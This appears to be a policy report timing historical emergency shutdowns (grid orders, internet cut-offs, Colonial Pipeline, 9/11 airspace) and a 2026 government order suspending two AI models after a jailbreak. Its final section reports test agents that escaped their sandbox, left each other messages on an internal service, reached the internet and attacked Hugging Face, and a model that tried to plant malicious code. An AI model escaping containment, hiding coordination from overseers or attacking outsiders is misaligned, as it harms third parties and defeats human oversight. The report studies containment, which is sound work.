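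Load shedding would be even harder to justify, because disconnecting customers relieves a shortage or an overload, and at nine o'clock there is neither. The utility could also object that cutting off customers for no electrical reason would break its duty under state law to serve them, and so invoke the exception for instructions that violate regulatory or statutory requirements. If the agent threatened a hospital or a bank but not the grid, the coordinator would have no reliability ground for ordering a disconnection, just as the Secretary of Energy would have none under section 215A.

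The utility can disconnect its own control computers without an instruction. If an unplanned loss of its monitoring, control or communications equipment lasted 30 minutes or more, it would have to notify the coordinator and the neighbours it knows are affected. It would still have to ensure that someone assessed the state of its system every half-hour, which is difficult without incoming data. The utility could arrange for the coordinator to do this, because NERC requires only that the assessment take place. Without that arrangement, it might hesitate to disconnect the computers for fear of breaking the standard.

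European operators have one trigger that fits a software failure better. Under the European Union's 2017 emergency and restoration code, a transmission operator can activate its defence plan when the system is in an "emergency state" and ordinary remedies are not enough, or when its security analysis shows that a measure is needed. Companion rules count a failure of the operator's own monitoring, switching or communication tools as an emergency state if it lasts longer than 30 minutes, even if voltage and frequency are normal. This would cover an AI that disabled the control room for that long, but not one that was only under suspicion while every tool still worked. Even in an emergency state, the code allows manual disconnection of customers only for overloads, low voltage and shortages of power, so an operator that had lost only its tools could declare an emergency but would still have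 no ground for disconnecting anyone.

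## How long past cut-offs took

People have shut down a fuel pipeline, a health service's computers, several countries' internet links and all US airspace. Carrying out the cut-off usually took between 13 minutes and a day. Deciding on it took about an hour in the two cases with good records of the time, but the governments that shut down the internet have mostly not disclosed when they made the decision. The US Department of Energy has signed emergency orders covering data centres within about a day of a request, but the grid operator that received them did not use the ones it held in January and July 2026.

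| Case | Start of the clock | Order time | Execution time | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 11 September 2001 | First crash, 8:46 a.m. | 56 minutes | About 2½ hours | Two days to the first airline flights |
| Egypt's internet, January 2011 | Mass protests, from 25 January | Not public | About 13 minutes between the first and last of five main providers | Five days |
| Iran's internet, November 2019 | Fuel-price protests, from 15 November | Not public | About a day | Five days to the first partial return |
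| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | Ransom note, just before 5 a.m. | About 55 minutes | 15 minutes | Five days to restart |
| Ireland's health service, 14 May 2021 | First signs of ransomware, overnight | A few hours, including execution | Included in the order time | Four months |
| Afghanistan's internet, 29 September 2025 | No announced trigger | Not public | About an hour | Two days |
| Orders on data centres' backup power, 2026 | Request by the grid operator PJM | Same day to three days | Not used in January or July | None needed |

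The execution times in the table for internet shutdowns are minimums, because measurements show when networks went offline, but an official may have telephoned the carriers hours before.

### The 2026 orders on data centres

Six times between January and October 2026, the Secretary of Energy used section 202(c) to let PJM call on backup generators at the many data centres in its region. The requests and orders have public dates, so they are the best series for measuring how fast the federal government signs an emergency electricity order.

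| PJM's request | Order | Expiry | Did PJM use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 26 January | 2 February, after an extension | No |
| 17 May | 18 May | 20 May | Not stated |
| 27 June | 30 June | 7 July, after an extension | No, but it issued warnings on 2 and 3 July |
| 13 July | 14 July | 21 July | No |
| 1 September | 1 September | 8 September | Not stated |
| 11 October | 12 October | 16 October | Not stated |

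The orders' wording varied little. According to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the January order let PJM direct backup generation at data centres and other large customers to run as a last resort before or during an Energy Emergency Alert 3, so a data centre that obeyed would have kept computing. The May order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), exempts generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, defence sites, water treatment works, gas pipelines and similar facilities. PJM had to tell the department within a day if it directed any generator to run.

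In June, PJM asked for something closer to a cut-off. Its January application, Bryson's (2026) *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, had asked only to direct data centres to use their generators instead of grid power. In June, Bryson also wanted the order to make clear that utilities could help "by disconnecting large loads from utility source powers". The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended the June order, does not include this wording. It authorises PJM, together with the utilities, to direct the generators to run. A utility could argue that disconnecting a customer is a way of carrying out that direction, but a data centre that refused to switch to its generators could argue otherwise.

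#### How fast the department signed

The department signed two of the six orders, and both extensions, on the day PJM asked for them. It signed three more the day after the request. The June order took three days, but PJM had proposed that timetable. Bryson wrote on a Saturday and asked for an order by noon the following Tuesday, ahead of a heat wave due to peak on Thursday. The public notices give dates without hours, so "same day" could mean 40 minutes or 14 hours, a difference that is decisive for a failure that spreads in six hours.

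The dates also leave out the preparation. The Secretary had written to grid operators about backup generators on 22 January, four days before PJM's first request, and had already approved a similar order for Texas. PJM could cite both, and by May it could also cite its own January order. Each later application reused much of the one before. PJM was still working on its July request on the day of the order, when it updated an exhibit at 4:54 p.m., according to the Department of Energy's list. That request also covered power stations that needed permission to exceed their pollution limits.

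PJM applied on 23 October to keep running Unit 4 of the Wagner power station in Maryland, and the Secretary agreed on 18 November, 26 days later, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026). In May the department had approved a request for the same unit on the day it arrived. The statute and the power station were the same, so the law can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the autumn request was less urgent, because it concerned demand over the coming months. Officials seem to approve requests quickly when the applicant shows them a date by which power might be lost.

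#### Whether anyone left the grid

PJM "did not need to implement the order" in January, according to *Manual 13, Emergency Operations Revision 98* (Dajewski, 2026). In its notices for May, September and October, the department announced the authority but did not record whether PJM used it. The July record is the most detailed because PJM (2026) published a timed log of its emergency steps.

On 2 July PJM faced the highest demand in its history. At 11:30 a.m. it called on customers who are paid to cut their use, starting with those who need two hours' notice. It called the one-hour group at 12:30 and the half-hour group at 3:45 p.m. At 5:00 it declared alert level 2. At 5:32 it warned that it might direct large customers onto backup generators, and four minutes later it told every available power station around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia to run at full output. Demand on the grid peaked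 at 5:55 (Dajewski, 2026, *June Hot Weather Operations*). PJM withdrew the warning at 8:20 without having told anyone to switch, and did the same with a warning it issued for Virginia the next day.

Hanson (2026), writing for the regional body that enforces reliability standards, confirms in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* that PJM never took the step beyond the warning and that no customers were blacked out. However, the Department of Energy wrote that conditions that evening "nearly compelled" PJM to use the generators. Customers did cut their demand by thousands of megawatts on 2 July, but they had signed contracts to do so, and PJM did not need the emergency order to call on them.

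PJM deliberately took six hours to get from the first step to the warning, because its procedure requires it to exhaust milder measures first. That works on a hot afternoon, when forecasters have already predicted how demand will rise, but it would be a bad way to handle a failure whose speed nobody knows.

#### The fifteen minutes that nobody has tested

If PJM had given the order, customers would have had 15 minutes to move to their generators, but the actual execution time might have been longer. According to PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), PJM would instruct the companies that own the transmission lines, those companies would instruct the local utilities, and the utilities would contact each data centre through the account representative who normally handles its business. That representative may be hard to reach late on a Saturday.

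The written procedure is dated 27 January, a day after the order it was meant to carry out, and PJM sent its explanation to large customers two days after that. For at least a day, PJM had the authority but no agreed way to use it. In April it was still gathering basic facts. In *Manual 13 Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure Summer Prep*, Hatch (2026) asked utilities how many megawatts could switch immediately, within 30 minutes, within an hour, or later. PJM planned a drill for 19 May, which turned out to fall during the May order.

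### National internet shutdowns

Egypt's internet shutdown in January 2011 is still the clearest case to follow minute by minute. Internet providers continually announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and when a provider withdraws its announcements, the rest of the world can no longer send it traffic. Jim Cowie of Renesys, a company that monitored these announcements, published the sequence for the night of 27–28 January. Telecom Egypt, the state-controlled incumbent, began withdrawing at 12:12 a.m. Cairo time. Raya followed within a minute, Link Egypt at 12:17, Etisalat Misr at 12:19 and Internet Egypt at 12:25.

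Cowie thought the pattern looked like people receiving telephone calls one after another. An automatic switch would have taken all the providers down together. Vodafone, one of the mobile operators, said afterwards that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected for another three days. It has never been clear whether officials spared it on purpose. During those three days, anyone relying on the cut-off for containment would still have had an open path through Noor. The other providers returned within a fairly short period on 2 February, after a little over five days offline.

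Iran's shutdown in November 2019 took far longer, about 24 hours. Protests over fuel prices began on the 15th. Mobile operators started to go offline on the 16th, and most of the fixed-line networks followed over several hours. NetBlocks, which measures national connectivity, recorded a fall in stages to around 5% of normal. Some providers withdrew their routes, as the Egyptian providers had done, while others kept announcing routes but stopped passing traffic.

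The cut-off was delayed partly because Iranian officials kept domestic banking and government sites running on a national network while they cut links abroad. Engineers therefore had to separate two kinds of traffic that shared the same equipment. Iran's shutdown is closer than Egypt's to isolating one sector, and it shows that a selective cut-off can take a long time. Partial service returned after about five days.

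Afghanistan's internet shutdown of September 2025 is the best-documented recent case of an entire country losing access at once. The Taliban had already cut fibre-optic service in several provinces earlier that month. On 29 September, the internet company Cloudflare saw fixed-line providers lose service just after 4:00 p.m. local time and regain it before 4:30, while two large mobile networks stayed up. Just after 5:00, the whole country lost service. Nobody has explained the first interruption. It may have been a test or a failed first attempt, and if so, about an hour passed between the first attempt and a complete cut-off. Service returned on 1 October, roughly 48 hours later. The shutdown also disconnected banks, airlines, and aid agencies that were still responding to a recent earthquake.

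Iran shut down its internet again on 8 January 2026, during a new wave of protests. Cloudflare measured a fall in traffic of nearly 90% in the half-hour after 8:00 p.m. in Tehran, and almost nothing was left by 10:15. Most of the country's newer-format internet addresses had already disappeared that afternoon, so the engineers had started earlier than the collapse in traffic suggests. Even so, they took an evening to do what had taken a day in 2019. They had had six years and several smaller shutdowns in which to practise and centralise control, but the measurements can't show how much practice or centralisation contributed to the speed.

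#### Why the number of carriers matters

A cut-off is complete only when the slowest carrier has finished. If an official telephones the carriers one at a time, each additional carrier adds the time of another call. Contacting them all at once avoids this, but each additional carrier is still another chance for something to go wrong. An engineer may not answer, a lawyer may want the order in writing, or someone may forget a router.

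Suppose each carrier has a 95% chance of disconnecting within 30 minutes, independently of the others. The chance that all of them finish in time is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, with five carriers, and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with 50. Real carriers are not independent, since a badly worded order would delay all of them, but adding carriers still makes it less likely that all will finish in time. This also explains why governments that want this power try to route traffic through a few gateways. Iran's international links run through a small number of state-controlled gateways, and Afghanistan's fibre backbone belongs to a state company.

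The United States has thousands of internet providers and no common gateway, so a President who closed the country's networks under section 706 would wait a long time for the last providers to disconnect. Isolating the utility in the example is a smaller job. The utility may buy connections from only three or four carriers, and its own engineers can unplug all of them without outside help. They would still have to know about every link, including any mobile modem that a contractor installed in a substation years ago.

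### Companies and agencies that cut off their own systems

#### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee in its control room found a ransom note on a computer and told the operations supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told a Senate committee the following month that staff began closing the pipeline at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles were shut.

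The supervisor did not need a board meeting or a government order, because the company let its staff stop work when they saw a danger. The supervisor knew little about the intrusion. The intruders were in Colonial's business network, and the fear was that they could reach the computers that run the pipeline. Investigators later found no evidence that they had. The decision still looks right given what the control room knew at 5:55, because finding out how far the intruders had got would have taken days.

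The 55 minutes before the shutdown are harder to divide between passing the message up and deciding, and the supervisor's order may have come well before 5:55. Even 70 minutes from the note to a closed pipeline is impressive for a system with some 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, DC. But the pipeline closed eight days after the intruders first got in, on 29 April, through an old remote-access account.

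Colonial could stop the pipeline in 15 minutes, but it did not restart it until the afternoon of 12 May and returned to normal service three days later. By then drivers had emptied thousands of petrol stations, partly through panic buying. The next year, the federal pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, mostly because it thought Colonial had not prepared properly for running and restarting the line by hand.

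#### Ireland's health service

A week after Colonial's shutdown, the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public hospitals and clinics, switched off all its computer systems. Criminals had begun encrypting them in the early hours of 14 May. Hospitals reported problems overnight, managers invoked the organisation's critical-incident process, and by breakfast time the service had announced the shutdown. It also disconnected the national health network from the internet. Staff at thousands of sites went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled a large share of their outpatient appointments.

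The accountancy firm PwC's December 2021 report for the service's board found that an employee had opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. Antivirus software detected the attackers' tools on that computer on 31 March, but it had been set only to monitor them, not to block them. On 13 May, the day before the attack, the antivirus supplier emailed the service's security team about threats on at least 16 systems, and the team asked for the servers to be restarted. The same criminals had also entered the Department of Health's network, but the department detected them and stopped most of the damage.

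The Irish managers acted quickly once they could see what was happening, but their organisation had missed the attack for eight weeks. By the time they disconnected the system, the criminals had encrypted much of it. The cut-off may have limited the damage but couldn't undo it. Although the criminals gave the service a free decryption key on 20 May, it took until 21 September to restore about 99% of its applications.

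#### US airspace on 11 September 2001

The first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and the second at 9:03. At about 9:25 the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre in Virginia stopped all take-offs nationwide. Ben Sliney, the centre's national operations manager, was on his first day in the job. At 9:42, after learning from the television news that a plane had struck the Pentagon, he ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport.

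Nobody had ordered every plane to land before. Sliney did not know how many planes had been hijacked, and checking each one would have taken longer than landing them all. Controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft, and by about 12:15 p.m. the airspace was clear of civilian flights. Canada took in more than 200 aircraft that were crossing the oceans. Airlines could fly again from 13 September, although Reagan National Airport, close to the Pentagon, stayed shut until 4 October.

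The order to land came 56 minutes after the first crash and 39 minutes after the second, which made an accident implausible. Carrying it out took about two and a half hours because planes had to reach an airport before they could land. It still went smoothly. The order was unprecedented, but it required no new skills because controllers and pilots land planes every day.

### How far to trust these times

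The 2026 dates probably make the Department of Energy look faster than it would be in an unexpected emergency. Forecasters had warned of each summer heat wave days ahead, and PJM began recalling power stations from maintenance on 25 June, five days before the order it wanted for the first week of July. The October order involved no heat wave, but its cause was also predictable. The Department of Energy (2026), in *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, attributes it to high demand during the season when many plants and lines close for planned work. Writing for PJM, Souder adds in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (2026) that because of data centres, the grid no longer has easy autumn months. An emergency involving an AI agent would come without days of warning, and the first application for such an emergency would have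 no earlier application to copy.

The record is also biased towards success. Chief executives testify about closing a pipeline in 15 minutes, but nobody writes a report when a control room argues for three hours and the problem goes away. Slow decisions are recorded when the result is bad enough, as in Ireland and in the Ohio blackout of 2003, where operators did not shed load in time, but ordinary hesitations are missing. For the shutdowns in Egypt, Iran and Afghanistan, outsiders timed the disconnection to the minute but know almost nothing about the deliberation.

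None of these events was an AI failure, and that probably matters most for the time taken to recognise the problem. Colonial learned what had happened from a ransom note, and Sliney learned of the Pentagon attack from television. Operators can detect heat with a thermometer, and a government that shuts down its own internet has nothing to diagnose. An AI maintenance agent that alters switching schedules, by contrast, might leave a few odd entries that a tired engineer attributes to a colleague. The execution times should carry over better, since opening a switch or blocking a route takes the same time whatever the reason.

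### Fast and slow cases

The fastest decisions came from people who were already running the system and had the right to stop it. Colonial's supervisor, Sliney, and the Texas grid operators who ordered load shedding in 2021 did not ask anyone for permission. They also did not have to work out which part was at fault, because they stopped the entire pipeline, landed every plane, or cut off whole neighbourhoods.

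Their staff already knew the steps. This may be the most useful lesson for anyone planning a cut-off, because practice is easier to arrange than a new law. An operator that regularly disconnects its control network for an hour will do it quickly in an emergency. One with a signed order but an untested procedure, as PJM had in January, may spend the first hour looking for telephone numbers.

Cut-offs took longer when those in charge had to reach many separate organisations or tried to keep part of the service running. Both slowed Iran's cut-off in 2019. Asking an outside authority also added time, even when the official was willing, although the number of hours can't be worked out from the PJM orders. In both ransomware cases, by far the longest delay came before anyone in charge knew there was a decision to make.

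A quick cut-off did not always lead to a quick recovery. Colonial Pipeline shut down in 15 minutes but took five days to restart. The Irish health service shut down its systems in one night and took four months to recover, though the attackers caused most of that delay. People who decide fast by stopping everything are in effect accepting a longer recovery. A supervisor can usually defend that for a pipeline. It is harder to defend for a regional power supply, because the person deciding would know that hospitals would be running on generators by the second day.

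Under the six-hour limit in the earlier example, officials would have had an hour and 40 minutes to decide and give the order. Colonial and the aviation command centre, both acting on unmistakable warnings, would have met that deadline. The Secretary of Energy might have met it in the cases where the request and the order carry the same date, if the application had been ready by nine in the evening and someone at the department had been there to read it.

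## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The public had lost access by about 10 p.m. Eastern Time. The department acted under export law, so it needed no emergency declaration or judge's approval. Unlike the shutdowns timed so far, this one involved AI. It is a rare public record of how fast a government can take a widely used AI out of service, although conditions were unusually favourable to speed.

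### The warning and the deadline

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

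Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

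The two sides describe Friday differently. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarised the press reports, describes three calls between officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei asked for more time and information, and did not commit to a withdrawal.

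The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply after the letter. Axios instead starts the 90 minutes at a 1 p.m. call, before the letter. The Axios version is more likely to be right, because Axios reported the call the next day, while Spencer Fane's account appeared five weeks later, and Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls. The deadline would then have expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before officials sent anything binding.

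Anthropic received the order by letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Bloomberg later saw a copy of the letter. Its report, reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), confirms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reasons for the restrictions but threatened civil and criminal penalties.

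### From the letter to the shutdown

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. He did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

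| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Government's call, 1 p.m. | Letter, 5:21 p.m. | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Letter | Anthropic's public notice of the suspension, 8:50 p.m. | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| Letter | Amazon's notice to its cloud customers, 9:26 p.m. | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| Letter | Users lose Fable 5, about 10 p.m. | About 4 hours 40 minutes |

The 8:50 notice comes from a copy of Anthropic's status page in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The later notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), told customers that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access in all regions. The shutdown therefore required action by a second company, even with one developer in charge. These notices show when the companies announced the shutdown, which may not be exactly when the last request failed. A fair estimate of the execution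 time is three and a half to five hours.

The order took about four hours measured from the 1 p.m. call, and roughly a day measured from Amazon's warning. Some of the preparation may have happened earlier. Herrera and Nolan note a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, officials had chosen their legal tool before they knew about the jailbreak.

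### Is-informed letters

The department used an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. The name comes from the export regulations, which let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence.

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before making it binding, a process that takes months. Congress exempted export controls from that requirement and from the usual provisions for judicial review (US Code, GovInfo). BIS can also issue an is-informed letter without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not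 need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Few of the powers covered so far require so little of the person signing. The department had used it before, mainly to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the chipmaker Nvidia received such letters in 2025. Those letters restricted specific products going to specific places, but Lutnick's covered every foreign person in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented.

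Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities give the military-intelligence concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict people of every nationality.

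The first ground may also require more procedure than the department followed. On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had completed the interagency and public notice process that the same section of the Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. A general exemption from rulemaking law does not obviously remove a specific duty in the export statute.

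### Is using a model an export?

When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the answer is sent over the internet, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the server. The order works only if this exchange counts as an export. If the user is a foreigner inside the United States, the exchange must count as a "deemed export", which is a release of controlled technology or source code to that person.

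BIS had previously taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says companies still rely on, the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

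The department could argue in two ways that remote access transfers controlled technology. First, a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation, so some of the model's technology may reach the rival. Second, the answers themselves might be controlled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. The second argument supports controls on dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which the two sides disputed.

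Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The objections look stronger, at least against an order this broad, but no court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As with the Campbell coal plant, the order had its effect long before a judge could rule on it.

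### The disputed evidence

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest version of the government's case. Rozenshtein summarizes him as saying that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The AI Daily Brief reports that officials on the Friday calls described an NSA review of Amazon's findings as "proof". When asked in July about Jassy's role, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. The government has not published that evaluation.

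Anthropic described the flaw as narrow, saying on 12 June that the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June it added that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

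Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The comparison is fairly good evidence that this particular finding gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked, which an official would fear most because the model behind Fable's safeguards was the one Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. An official could not have confirmed either claim in 90 minutes on Friday afternoon.

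### Getting the models back

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled by the next day. On 26 June Lutnick issued a letter letting a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

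Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company said that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If the centre did hold that view of the old safeguards, its assessment would have been useful on 12 June.

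Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented Legion LegalTech and so is not a neutral source, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. This matters to any hospital or utility that builds a service on one of these models, because it could lose the model again on a Friday evening.

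### Criticism and defence of the order

Critics objected most to the lack of a standard. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for published criteria, rules for emergency action and a way for companies to respond to the evidence. The department had not published a test that a model must fail before it issues an order, and no independent body had publicly tested this model for it. Security executives complained that the order mainly hurt defenders, who lost their best tool for finding flaws, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

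Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic was fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials justified singling out one company by telling Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, but that is hard to reconcile with a finding that weaker models could reproduce. The claim that the administration's well-documented hostility influenced the decision is an inference.

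Officials defended the order as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If officials sincerely believed hundreds of millions of people had access to a cyber weapon, waiting through the weekend for a fuller analysis would have been hard to justify. But Anthropic's response, which officials call a refusal, seems to have been a request for more time and evidence, made within hours of the first call. Anthropic had also told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

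Both sides say the government should sometimes be able to stop a model. Anthropic wants the law to set out a transparent process for using that power. Until Congress passes one of the bills that would create a standing shutdown power, officials facing a similar case may have few options besides another private letter.

### Speed with a willing company

Anthropic complied within hours with an order it publicly opposed. It had not agreed to withdraw the models when officials only asked, so the binding letter and its threat of penalties probably led it to comply. A company willing to challenge the order's weak legal basis could have taken longer to comply.

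Shutting the models down was also technically easy. They ran on computers belonging to Anthropic and a few cloud companies, and nothing in them interfered with the shutdown. Had Anthropic published the weights, the letter could not have stopped other people from running their own copies. The damage was limited too, because customers could move to Anthropic's older models that same night. A hospital disconnected from its network has no such substitute, and nobody in this case had to coordinate thousands of hospitals or cut any cables. The four hours and 40 minutes therefore can't be used to estimate how long it would take to disconnect an entire sector.

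Even this cut-off would have been too slow for the utility in the earlier example, because nine hours passed between the government's call and the loss of public access, and the limit was six. Export law would also be poorly suited to that case. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American users could lawfully have kept both models, and a US utility could have kept running its maintenance agent.

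A less famous request is closer to the utility's situation. Some weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly did so. Officials worried about a single agent could likewise first ask its provider to suspend one account, and use a legal order only if the provider refused.

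## How fast AI failures move and what evidence they leave

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted because of what an attacker might do with Anthropic's models. In two incidents in July, AI models attacked outsiders without anyone telling them to. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. OpenAI and AISI have published enough dates and times to show where the delays were.

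### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. The research model did most of the damage. The models ran as agents that were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities.

OpenAI let outside researchers study what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. They discovered that they could leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied software packages, and they also used it to reach the internet. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scoring worked.

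The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 5 July | The service has crashed. Staff find the intrusion and take the service offline |
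| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents break into an application that an outside customer runs at a cloud company |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract internal data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that unidentified AI agents attacked it |
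| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The longest delay was the 22 days between the first alert and the decision to stop the tests for good. Staff knew on 27 June that AI agents were behind the activity and which test they belonged to, so poor detection does not explain the delay. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the activity. On 5 July their colleagues found that agents had taken over the package service, fixed the flaws they knew about, and restarted the tests two days later. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet know that the agents had built a message board.

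OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The decision of 27 June was harder to get right than it now looks, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers. But agents had already reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at about that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour.

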